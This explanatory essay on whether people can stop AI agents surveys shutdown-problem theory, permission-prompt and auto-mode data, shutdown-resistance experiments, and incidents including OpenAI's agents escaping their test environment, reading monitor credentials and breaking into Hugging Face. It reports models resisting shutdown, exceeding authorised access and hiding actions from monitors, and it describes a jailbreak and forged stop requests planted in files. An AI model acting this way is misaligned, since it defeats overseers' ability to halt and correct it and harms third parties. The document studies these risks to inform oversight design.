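The planted commands support Green's premise, and the Uber crash fits his account of blame, although neither involved a government algorithm. Manheim and Homewood later disputed how far his conclusion reaches. They share his worry about people who are there only as a formality, but they think a human in the loop can exercise real control if designers build the system for it and can give a substantive argument that it works. This standard is close to Green's demand for evidence. It allows human oversight where the evidence is good, but does not support a rule that merely requires a person to be present.

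Anthropic opposes rules that make people approve every action, because it expects them to add friction without necessarily adding safety. It would instead test whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene. This test is reasonable but harder for a regulator to apply than a rule about approvals, and a company could claim to pass it without showing that anyone catches faults. Green's demand for evidence applies equally to a classifier that replaces the human reviewer.

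### How people supervise agents

Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts. This could be because they are careless or because nearly all the requests are safe. But a quarter of interactive sessions begin with the prompts switched off, which means many users have stopped reviewing individual commands.

People who let an AI agent work without approving each step haven't necessarily stopped supervising it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure is above 40 per cent. But experienced users interrupt more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (stretches of work between the agent's starting and stopping), compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten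 sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it needs correcting.

This could be better oversight, because someone who isn't clicking through prompts can follow the work as a whole and may notice that a series of harmless-looking commands is leading to harm. But the interruption figures don't show that users catch dangerous actions. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17 per cent of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may simply take on harder tasks, which need more input. Software is also unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before releasing it.

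The agent can also stop itself. On complex tasks, Claude Code asks for clarification more often than people interrupt it. Asking helps when the agent detects its own uncertainty, but not when it is confidently wrong about which backups matter.

In August 2026 Anthropic made the classifier the default for most individual and team plans, so the agent no longer asks before each command. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those using the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. When the classifier misses something, the agent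 may do nine times as much work before a person looks.

### What helps people intervene

People oversee AI systems better when they have fewer, more important decisions to make. Users of Claude Code reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes but only 3 per cent of its individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must reflect taste rather than danger, but they show that people read the plans. Users can also correct a misunderstanding most easily when they review a plan. If the cloud agent had listed "delete unused backups" as a step, the engineer could have objected before it deleted anything.

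Software can hold individual risky actions for review and let the rest through. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents take through its programming interface are irreversible. If that held for the cloud agent, a person would have to review eight actions in every 1,000, and might be able to do so with some care. The estimate relies on Claude's own classifications, and the share would be higher for an agent whose job is deleting things.

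Software that screens an AI's actions will miss some that it should stop. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the auto mode classifier let through 17 per cent of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Only the user knows what she meant by an instruction such as "clean up", so cases where consent is in doubt are good ones to send to a person. Anthropic says that the classifier doesn't replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

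Bainbridge recommends making shutdown automatic when it is simple and cheap. She adds that nobody should build a process if it could fail too fast for a person to handle, no reliable automatic response exists, and the possible damage is unacceptable. When operators have several minutes to respond, practice can help. She suggests letting them control the process by hand for part of each shift or giving them time on a simulator. Training should cover general strategies as well as known faults, because nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault.

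A company could run such drills for its agents by planting a fake deletion request and timing how long staff take to notice it and decide what to do, which the company would otherwise have to guess. It should tell staff that drills happen, because Bainbridge warns that operators stop trusting a system if someone artificially makes it fail more often.

Drills also give people practice in stopping when they aren't sure. For that practice to carry over to a real emergency, the company has to promise in advance not to penalize anyone for a needless stop made in good faith, and keep the promise even when a stop is expensive. In the earlier example, this would remove the engineer's reason to wait until the chance of a fault was one in three. The argument for such a promise is based on incentives, not on a measured effect. The promise would be easier to keep if staff could start with one of the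 milder interventions, such as slowing the agent.

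## Would an AI system let itself be switched off?

An engineer who notices a fault in time and presses stop can still fail because the agent works against her. This can happen even if nobody programmed the agent to value its own survival. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagined a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess while it is off, so a plan that keeps it running serves that goal better than one that lets somebody unplug it.

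The cloud agent is in the same position if its only goal is a low bill. Stopping it would leave some files undeleted and the bill higher, so an agent that can predict being stopped has a reason to avoid it. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the paper behind the talk, Omohundro describes such tendencies as present "unless explicitly counteracted", so designers may be able to counteract them.

But most systems have more than one goal. The philosopher David Thorstad objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that staying on may serve one goal and harm another, such as respecting what people want. Whether an agent resists being switched off then depends on its goals and how much weight each has.

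Other researchers have tried to get around this by counting possible goals. Thorstad describes a model by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar in which training determines an agent's behaviour only in situations it has already met. They assume that in a new situation, every goal that fits the training is equally likely. If the agent could shut down or settle into any of nine other lasting states, only about one goal in ten would favour shutdown. Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood because AI models carry lessons over to new cases. An AI model that won't steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino one either. In response to an earlier argument by Turner and colleagues, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) similarly objects that how an agent would behave under most rearrangements of its values reveals little about how it will behave with the values it has.

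The argument gives a reason for an agent to resist being switched off, but it doesn't show how often agents will act on that reason. The reason is strongest for an agent that has one measurable target and gives no weight to the wishes of the person trying to stop it.

### What a corrigible system would do

Researchers call a system corrigible if it cooperates with correction even when its goals give it a reason not to. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set four conditions. The system must:

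- tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off
- not try to manipulate or deceive them
- tend to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break, or at least report the fault
- preserve people's ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it changes itself or creates other systems.

A cloud agent that obeyed every stop command but started copies that ignored them would fail the last condition.

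Soares and colleagues then tried to write a goal that would produce this behaviour in an agent with a single shutdown button. Their agent earns one score for doing its job and another for shutting down after someone presses the button. If the job is worth 10 points and shutting down is worth 4, the agent gains by keeping people away from the button. If shutting down is worth 15, it gains by getting someone to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. Equal scores remove both incentives, but the scores don't stay equal, because the agent's prospects change as it works.

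Utility indifference, a technique from Stuart Armstrong, compensates an agent for being shut down. When someone presses the shutdown button, the agent receives the score it would have expected if nobody had, so its expected score is the same either way. Soares and colleagues proved that their version of this agent shuts down on command and won't give up any of its job score to change the chance that someone presses the button.

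Soares and colleagues also found two flaws in this compensation scheme. If the agent writes software for construction machines, it won't accept even a tiny inconvenience to make the machines obey a stop, because the compensation covers any penalty it would suffer when they fail to halt. The agent also has a reason to arrange its own shutdown when things go badly. Suppose a coin toss earns it 10 points for heads and nothing for tails, an average of 5. The agent could build an arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the compensation for a press would be 10, and the agent would expect 10 points either way. The researchers knew of no goal that met all their requirements.

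### The off-switch game

A machine could also have a reason to accept a stop because the stop gives it information. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that aims to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. The robot is considering an action worth U to her. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and let her decide.

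If she always decides correctly, she allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off when U is negative. She ends up with U or 0, whichever is larger. Writing E for the average over all the values the robot considers possible, letting her decide is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U and never less than 0,

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The robot therefore never loses by leaving the decision to her, and it gains if it thinks U could be either positive or negative.

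For example, let U be +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. Letting her decide has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, because she stops the action when U is −20.

But people make mistakes. If she errs with probability e in either direction, she blocks some good actions and allows some bad ones, and letting her decide is worth

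0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 20 × e = 9 − 11e

This is more than 7 only if e is below 2/11, or about 18 per cent. If the robot expects her to err more often than that, it will calculate that bypassing her would leave her better off.

A more confident robot has reason to defer only to a person who makes fewer mistakes. If it puts the chance of harm at 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10, acting is worth 9.7 and letting her decide is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, where e is her error rate, so the highest error rate at which it should defer falls to about 2 per cent. If it is certain that the action is good, any chance that she will stop it by mistake is a reason to bypass her, yet people most need to be able to stop a system that is confident and wrong.

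The robot also has little reason to defer to a careless supervisor. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, testers approved 86.4 per cent of the dangerous ones. If the human in the original example missed that share of harmful actions, the robot would do better to defer to her than to act without asking only if she wrongly blocked fewer than about 3 per cent of the good actions.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a machine should sometimes ignore people, and note that a self-driving car shouldn't let a toddler switch it off. In their model of human error, people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the result to any pattern of human error and any belief about U, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

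Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want can't propose anything useful. The game also makes the human the robot's only source of information. With another source, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself.

Soares and colleagues had already objected to relying on uncertainty. They imagined programmers who tell a machine to maximise people's inner satisfaction and expect to correct it by saying that they are dissatisfied. The machine might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better and still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because it would be uncertain only about which drug to use, not about the rule its programmers got wrong.

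### Learning from interruptions

Stopping a system during training can teach it to avoid being stopped. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied this in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) explains that a system that expects a reward for finishing its work may eventually learn to disable the button used to stop it.

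Suppose an agent earns 10 points for finishing a database upgrade and 6 for tidying old logs. An engineer halts half of the upgrades, and a halted upgrade earns nothing. Sarsa, a standard learning method, rates a step by what the agent did next, so the halts lower its rating for starting an upgrade to 5, and the agent switches to the logs. Q-learning, another standard method, rates a step by the best move available afterwards, even if the engineer prevented that move. It still rates starting an upgrade at 10, so the agent continues to prefer upgrades despite the interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is "safely interruptible" in this sense and that developers can easily modify Sarsa to have the same property.

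This method keeps a system from learning to avoid being stopped, but it doesn't make the system help people stop it. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) classifies the method as a variant of utility indifference, which gives an agent no reason to maintain equipment used only for shutdown or to make sure its sub-agents can be stopped.

### Thornley's theorem

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved that an agent can satisfy some ordinary-looking conditions and still interfere with its shutdown button. In the theorem that Thorstad examines, an agent can try to prevent a press, leave the button alone, or try to press it. Thornley assumes that the agent:

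1. ranks two options the same way whatever else is available
2. ranks options consistently, so that if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C
3. favours a higher chance of the outcome it prefers
4. is indifferent when probability shifts between outcomes it ranks equally
5. plans by predicting its later choices and working backwards
6. doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens as a result.

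If such an agent prefers the outcome it expects when the button stays unpressed to the one it expects after a press, it will reliably try to prevent the press. Doing so gives it the best chance of the outcome it prefers, and under the last assumption it has no objection to the means. If it has the opposite preference, it will try to press the button itself.

Thorstad challenges that last assumption. His dog prefers to eat whatever it finds on a walk, but drops it when he asks. Likewise, an agent that gives weight to people's wishes wouldn't be indifferent between obeying a shutdown request and defying it. The request is also evidence that something is wrong, so it may change what the agent expects to happen if it continues. To use the theorem to predict that agents would resist a stop even when they were about to cause an existential catastrophe, someone would have to show that the agents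 cared very little about people's wishes or were badly confused about them.

This is a good reply to predictions of catastrophe, but it is less reassuring about the cloud agent, which could give some weight to the engineer's wishes but more to lowering the bill. People also need to be able to stop a system whose training has gone wrong, and that training may have failed to instil respect for their wishes.

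Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length, so that they have no reason to prolong a run. Cullen and colleagues trained small agents this way to collect coins on a grid. The agents did nearly as well as possible whatever the length of the run, and were close to neutral about the length.

Thorstad argues that this neutrality makes an agent give up too much. In his example, a run lasts two moves unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent often learns to press it because the extra moves let it collect more coins. A fully neutral agent presses it only half the time, even if the extra moves would bring many more coins. A company would have to decide whether easier shutdown is worth losing that much work.

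### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Even an obedient system is unsafe if it can influence whether people ask it to stop. Carey and Everitt give the example of a chatbot trained to keep a user talking, which might steer the conversation so that the user never ends it. They therefore define "shutdown instructability" as a set of conditions on the system and its overseer together.

The first condition, obedience, requires the system and any sub-agents to shut down whenever the human asks. Vigilance requires that she ask whenever, given the information she has, continuing would be worse for her than shutting down. The system has to ensure this, for example by not deceiving her. Caution requires that shutting down leave her, on average, no worse off than a neutral level, which is set at zero. Without caution, a system could make itself so indispensable that nobody would ever want to stop it.

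Carey and Everitt prove that, on average, a system meeting all three conditions either benefits the human or does her no harm. When continuing would be worse than stopping, she asks the system to stop and it does. When she lets it continue, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The result is therefore at least as good on average as always stopping, and the caution condition requires that always stopping do no harm on average.

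Carey and Everitt acknowledge that their definition requires constant supervision, which may be impractical. The proof does not cover supervisors who are insufficiently vigilant, as most of Anthropic's testers were. The definition also allows some manipulation if the system does enough good at the same time. Such a system might cure cancer while manipulating its overseer into giving it more computing power.

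### Absolute priority for the stop command

Developers could instead rank obedience to a stop above everything else. Benavoli and colleagues (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, require that once a human wants a shutdown, the machine always has a better option than blocking it. "Non-Archimedean" means that no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another. A task worth 1,001 points would outweigh obedience worth 1,000, but no task could outweigh obedience that has absolute priority.

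An agent that gives shutdown commands absolute priority must sacrifice any amount of useful work for the slightest improvement in obedience. Soares and colleagues warned that a system required to preserve its shutdown behaviour "at all costs" might spend valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down. The agent would also have to obey a forged command, or one that arrives while it is moving a live database. Before giving commands this priority, designers would have to specify which commands are valid and what counts as a safe state.

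### Self-preservation or conflicting instructions?

In tests, some current models have interfered with their own shutdown. Researchers disagree about whether this shows a drive for self-preservation or a conflict between instructions to finish a task and instructions to stop.

Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models maths problems and announced a shutdown partway through. The three most capable models resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs, but they had a task to complete and no reason to think that stopping mattered more. When the researchers told them to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 2 per cent for its o3, but only to 72 per cent for xAI's Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its resistance to 2 per cent.

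Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting when given still clearer instructions. The models also stopped resisting when told that the developers planned to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. If a drive for self-preservation had caused the resistance, this information should have increased it.

*ShutdownMod*, a newer study by Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues including Thornley (2026), inserted stop requests into recordings of software work and observed how seven models responded in 63,000 tests. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from a trusted operator. Overall, the models failed to comply with 0.8 and 3.6 per cent of requests in two sets of benchmark tasks, and with 1.4 per cent in recordings of developers' real work. The highest failure rate for a single model was 11.7 per cent,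 for the open-weight Qwen 3.8 27B on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 did not exceed 0.3 per cent in any of the three settings.

Doubts about who sent the request explain some of these failures. On Terminal-Bench 2, Fable 5 failed to comply with 23 per cent of requests in separate runs without a signature to check, compared with none when it could check one. Models also misunderstood some requests. After receiving a message that it had nearly used up its budget and must stop, Kimi K3 decided to hurry and finish. In the developers' recordings, 18.5 per cent of the responses counted as failures came from models that agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing.

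Yet 60.8 per cent of the failures in those recordings came after the model had confirmed the signature, and some models wrote that they wanted to finish their work. Models failed 2.7 per cent of the time when told "Stop now, please", compared with 0.3 per cent when told that the task had been cancelled. Neither message mentioned ending the agent, but the cancellation left the agent with nothing to finish. This suggests that models resisted in order to complete the task, although Qwen accounted for nearly all the failures after "Stop now, please".

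Biyani and colleagues caution that a model's stated reasons don't establish its motives. They tested only goals given in the instructions, not goals a model might have acquired in training. Their method would also count an agent as fully compliant if it manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop.

Knowing why an AI system resists shutdown helps developers fix the problem, because clearer instructions can resolve a conflict between two orders, but the reason matters less to an engineer whose backups are disappearing. Even a harmless goal can lead a system to avoid shutdown, as with Omohundro's chess robot, which does so only to keep playing chess.

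### Designing for an agent that may not cooperate

If a company can't be sure that its agent will cooperate, it needs at least one way to stop the agent without the agent's consent, such as revoking the agent's access keys from outside. Soares and colleagues consider it unwise to build a system that has a reason to resist shutdown and then rely on barriers to contain it, because a more capable system may find a way around them. OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment in July 2026, which supports that warning. But nobody has shown how to reliably remove the reason to resist, so companies that run capable agents today still need barriers. Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at every site where someone could halt it, with further safeguards in case the stop fails.

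The agent's cooperation is still useful, because it may be the only one that knows how to cancel a half-finished job safely. The engineer could ask it to stop, then withdraw its keys 30 seconds later, whether or not it has replied. At the average failure rate on Terminal-Bench 2, the agent would ignore or refuse about 36 requests in 1,000, and withdrawing the keys would still cut off its access in those cases.

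The company also has to prevent strangers from stopping the agent. Biyani and colleagues hid forged stop requests in files that the models read while working, and gave the models no way to check signatures. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 forged requests, Fable 5 for one and Qwen for none. Qwen also ignored nearly half of the genuine requests on the same benchmark when it had no signature to check, so its result is less impressive than it looks. Signed commands allow a company to require the agent to obey its engineers without requiring it to obey everyone.

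Before relying on an agent's cooperation, the company should test it at several points in a task, because the failure rate can change as the work proceeds. On Terminal-Bench 2, Qwen's failure rate fell from 21.6 per cent near the start of a task to 2.9 per cent near the end. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 1.6 to 6.1 per cent. The company's own records would make good test material. Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, and AI judges found tests built from developers' real conversations harder to recognise than those built from benchmarks.

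## What happened when AI systems had to be stopped?

In most recorded cases of AI harm, nobody stopped the system. Perez reached this conclusion from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms maintained by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative. His copy, from May 2026, contained 1,480 incidents, the earliest from 2003. He used 80 to develop his method and studied the other 1,400.

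Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately read every incident and recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and what could have stopped it. Perez settled their disagreements by rules he had set in advance, and decided the disputed cases involving agents or physical harm himself. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

### Who stopped the systems

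Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 incidents, or about 80 per cent. Companies themselves decided on 76 of the 241 stops. In 2016, for example, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day after it began posting racist messages. Government agencies ordered 58 stops, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off 34 systems. Built-in technical cut-offs, what people usually mean by a kill switch, stopped only 32.

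Perez doesn't count a later apology, patch or lawsuit as a stop. In 2016 a security robot ran into a small child in a Californian shopping mall and resumed its patrol once the path was clear. The mall docked its robots within days, but Perez records no stop because the harm was already over. He does, however, count Uber's suspension of its test programme after the fatal crash in Tempe. The boundary is evidently hard to draw, and the 80 per cent figure partly depends on where it is drawn. Perez reports that settling the contested cases the other way would raise the figure to about 86 per cent.

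The database also misses many successful stops. If the engineer halts the cloud agent before it deletes a backup, journalists are unlikely to hear of it. The 80 per cent figure therefore covers only harms that became public, half of them since about 2024. It does not measure the share of all AI faults that go unstopped.

### Missing authority and missing technology

Perez found no incident in which a stop was impossible even in principle. In 340 of the 972 unstopped cases, a stop was available and nobody used it. Another 506 lacked the authority to order or carry out a stop, and the remaining 126 lacked the technology.

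American courts used COMPAS, a program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend, for years after critics had documented its errors and racial bias. Switching it off would have been easy, but no institution had been given the authority to suspend it.

Perez concludes that for most harms, stopping AI is more a legal problem than a technical one. This conclusion depends heavily on how he classifies deepfakes and other fabricated content that spreads through platforms. He counts these as legal gaps because the victims mainly lack someone with a legal duty to act and a remedy that works across borders. But he also notes that nobody can reliably screen out such content in advance, and he accepts that a reader who gives this more weight would classify many of the cases as technical.

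The balance is reversed for agents, with authority missing in 5 cases and technology missing in 30. Those 30 cases involved 15 vehicles, 8 robots, 6 software agents and 1 other system.

His figures also imply that, among the incidents that weren't stopped, a stop was available more often when the system was an agent. The database has 120 incidents involving agents, of which 38 were stopped. In 35 of the other 82, the authority or technology to stop the system was missing. In the remaining 47, or 57 per cent of the 82, a stop was available but nobody used it. The equivalent share for systems that aren't agents was 33 per cent. Neither a new legal power nor a better switch would have been enough in those 47 cases.

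These numbers are less solid than they look. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80 per cent of incidents, and on what could have stopped it in 60 per cent. Some of that agreement is luck. Because most incidents involve no stop, two coders who guessed in the same proportions would agree on the first question about 63 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

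(0.80 − 0.63) / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 0.46

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa for the second question was 0.32. Perez points out that kappa understates agreement when most cases fall into one category, but he has no agreement figure for the choice between missing authority and missing technology. He also rechecked 24 difficult incidents on which both models had agreed, and changed the classification of five. All the figures for agents depend on the models' ratings of how autonomous a system was, which were among the least reliable.

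Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped. In 2022 a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it. In 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok kept inserting a political claim into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. The data include so few software agents that they are little help in understanding a case like the cloud agent. Two stops in the summer of 2026, after Perez's copy of the database ends, are more informative.

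### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with some of these safeguards lifted, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies.

Three days later, at 5:21 pm US Eastern time, Anthropic received a US government order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order required the company to cut off every foreign national from both models, in or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to an Axios headline that Perez cites. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a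 US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described the order as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model (one among the most capable of its time). It also advised companies to search their software for anything that still sent requests to the two models, including settings that automatically chose the latest model.

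The government was concerned about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disputed that this justified a withdrawal. It had seen the technique reveal a few minor known software flaws, which it had found other public models could detect without a jailbreak. Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* that Anthropic had received only verbal details of the technique, which consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to every developer would block almost all new releases.

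Anthropic obeyed the order but objected to it. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models if a law sets out a fair and open process based on technical facts. Most public information about the dispute comes from Anthropic, which was losing business. The government has published neither the order nor a specific finding of danger, so outsiders cannot judge whether the jailbreak was as harmless as Anthropic claimed.

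The models returned in stages. Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the demonstrated jailbreak, regained permission to offer access on 30 June, and made Fable 5 available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Perez also mentions a commitment to protocols for future releases. He considers this staged, evidence-based return a good example to follow, because most rules on stopping AI don't cover restarts.

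The government feared what people might do with the two models. The episode is good evidence that a developer can halt a closed model within hours. But neither model had acted on its own against Anthropic's intentions, so the episode doesn't show that anyone would notice if one did.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI had that problem a month later. It was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model OpenAI never intended to release. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to get help with the test.

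Perez summarises an independent investigation by Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks. The investigators counted about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a message board of their own, and about 700 joined the attack.

In the technical report it published in August 2026, OpenAI gives the sequence of warnings and responses:

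| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the test, and the responders on call advised that they didn't need to stop it |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of a shared software store. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
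| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion |
| 19 July | A new alert reached OpenAI at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the test at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face compared findings and identified OpenAI's agents as the likely source |
| 29 July | OpenAI found and shut down one more version of the research model |

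The alarm worked on 27 June, and staff found the cause. They knew that agents were using the message board and probing the network, but they let the test continue. The incident belongs with the 47 cases in Perez's data in which somebody could have stopped an agent but didn't.

The restart on 7 July also failed. OpenAI had rebuilt the software store and blocked the routes the agents had used, but it hadn't dealt with the behaviour that caused the damage. Within about a day, the agents found another way out. The leaders responsible for incidents didn't yet understand why the message board mattered, although one of the company's teams had seen it in May.

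Hugging Face's security staff, helped by their own AI agents, detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing where it came from. They could lock the intruders out, for example by replacing stolen credentials, but they couldn't halt agents running on OpenAI's computers. Six days after the intrusion ended, agents in OpenAI's tests were attacking OpenAI's own systems, which set off the alert on 19 July.

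The source of the attack remained unknown for nine days after an agent first ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and for four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) highlights how OpenAI learned that its agents were the source. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that its agents had found, and discovered that Hugging Face had already revoked them because an attacker had stolen them.

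On 19 July, OpenAI first tried to stop the test five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. In that time the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm, and gained full control of one of the underlying machines. An agent solved the test problem at 17:34, three minutes before responders began to shut the test down.

Stopping every copy took longer still. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with this family of research models had ended. On 25 July OpenAI halted all training and use of the model mainly responsible, along with models derived from it. On 29 July it shut down another saved version that was still running with little traffic. OpenAI needed ten days to find the last copy even with full control of its own computers, so a company with agents spread over several cloud providers shouldn't assume it would be faster.

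Almost all of this account comes from OpenAI. The company asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes both the decision of 27 June and the slow response of 19 July. But OpenAI's account is unflattering enough to be credible. The company concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded more bluntly that OpenAI had missed some warnings and failed to act on them.

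### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now uses software to monitor its models' written reasoning and actions during training and tests. The software should alert staff within 30 minutes of flagging something suspicious, and the most serious alerts go to people on call at any hour. If they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

The new rule reverses the default that failed in June, when the responders could let the test run because nobody had shown that it had to stop. Under the new rule, they would have had to pause it because the alarm was plainly real. If the alert on 19 July counted as serious enough, the rule would have required a pause by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets.

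An hour to detect the problem and decide what to do would also have been fast enough to limit the damage at Hugging Face. The agents took just under 13 hours to get from running code on one of its machines to controlling several groups of machines. But the rule still relies on tired people to stop their colleagues' work in the middle of the night. OpenAI says it is building a system to end a test automatically if nobody answers. It is also developing tools to halt all tests of a given kind at once, and plans to specify who may pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart.

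OpenAI claims that its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but OpenAI made this judgement after it knew what the agents had done, and the next deviation may look different. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the monitoring also adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

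### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI also stopped work that hadn't visibly gone wrong. Immediately after the incident, it paused research use of its most advanced models wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. Staff checked each type of work separately before letting it resume.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its reasons were the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach "Critical", a level of hacking ability that the company's safety policy treats as especially dangerous.

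The pause was partial. On that date, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run and much of the work on Astra were still on hold, while smaller training runs and tests continued, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also reported. OpenAI wanted to use the smaller runs to gather evidence that its safeguards worked before it started the large one. Work on Astra could resume only after staff had moved it into more secure environments, and they moved safety research first.

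In September another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and resumed 11 days later, on 1 October. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the new arrangement, in which the company trains and tests models in offline environments.

Before restarting training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape. The agents got out of their isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet, and OpenAI then fixed the flaws they had used. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That is a much weaker claim than saying no such route exists, but it is probably the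 most that this kind of test could support.

OpenAI set its own conditions for restarting and judged whether it had met them. On 22 October METR and Redwood disclosed several weaknesses they had found in its internal systems during a trial review earlier in the year. One of them could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had repaired every flaw affecting its product safeguards, but they hadn't verified the repairs. By then OpenAI had also informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

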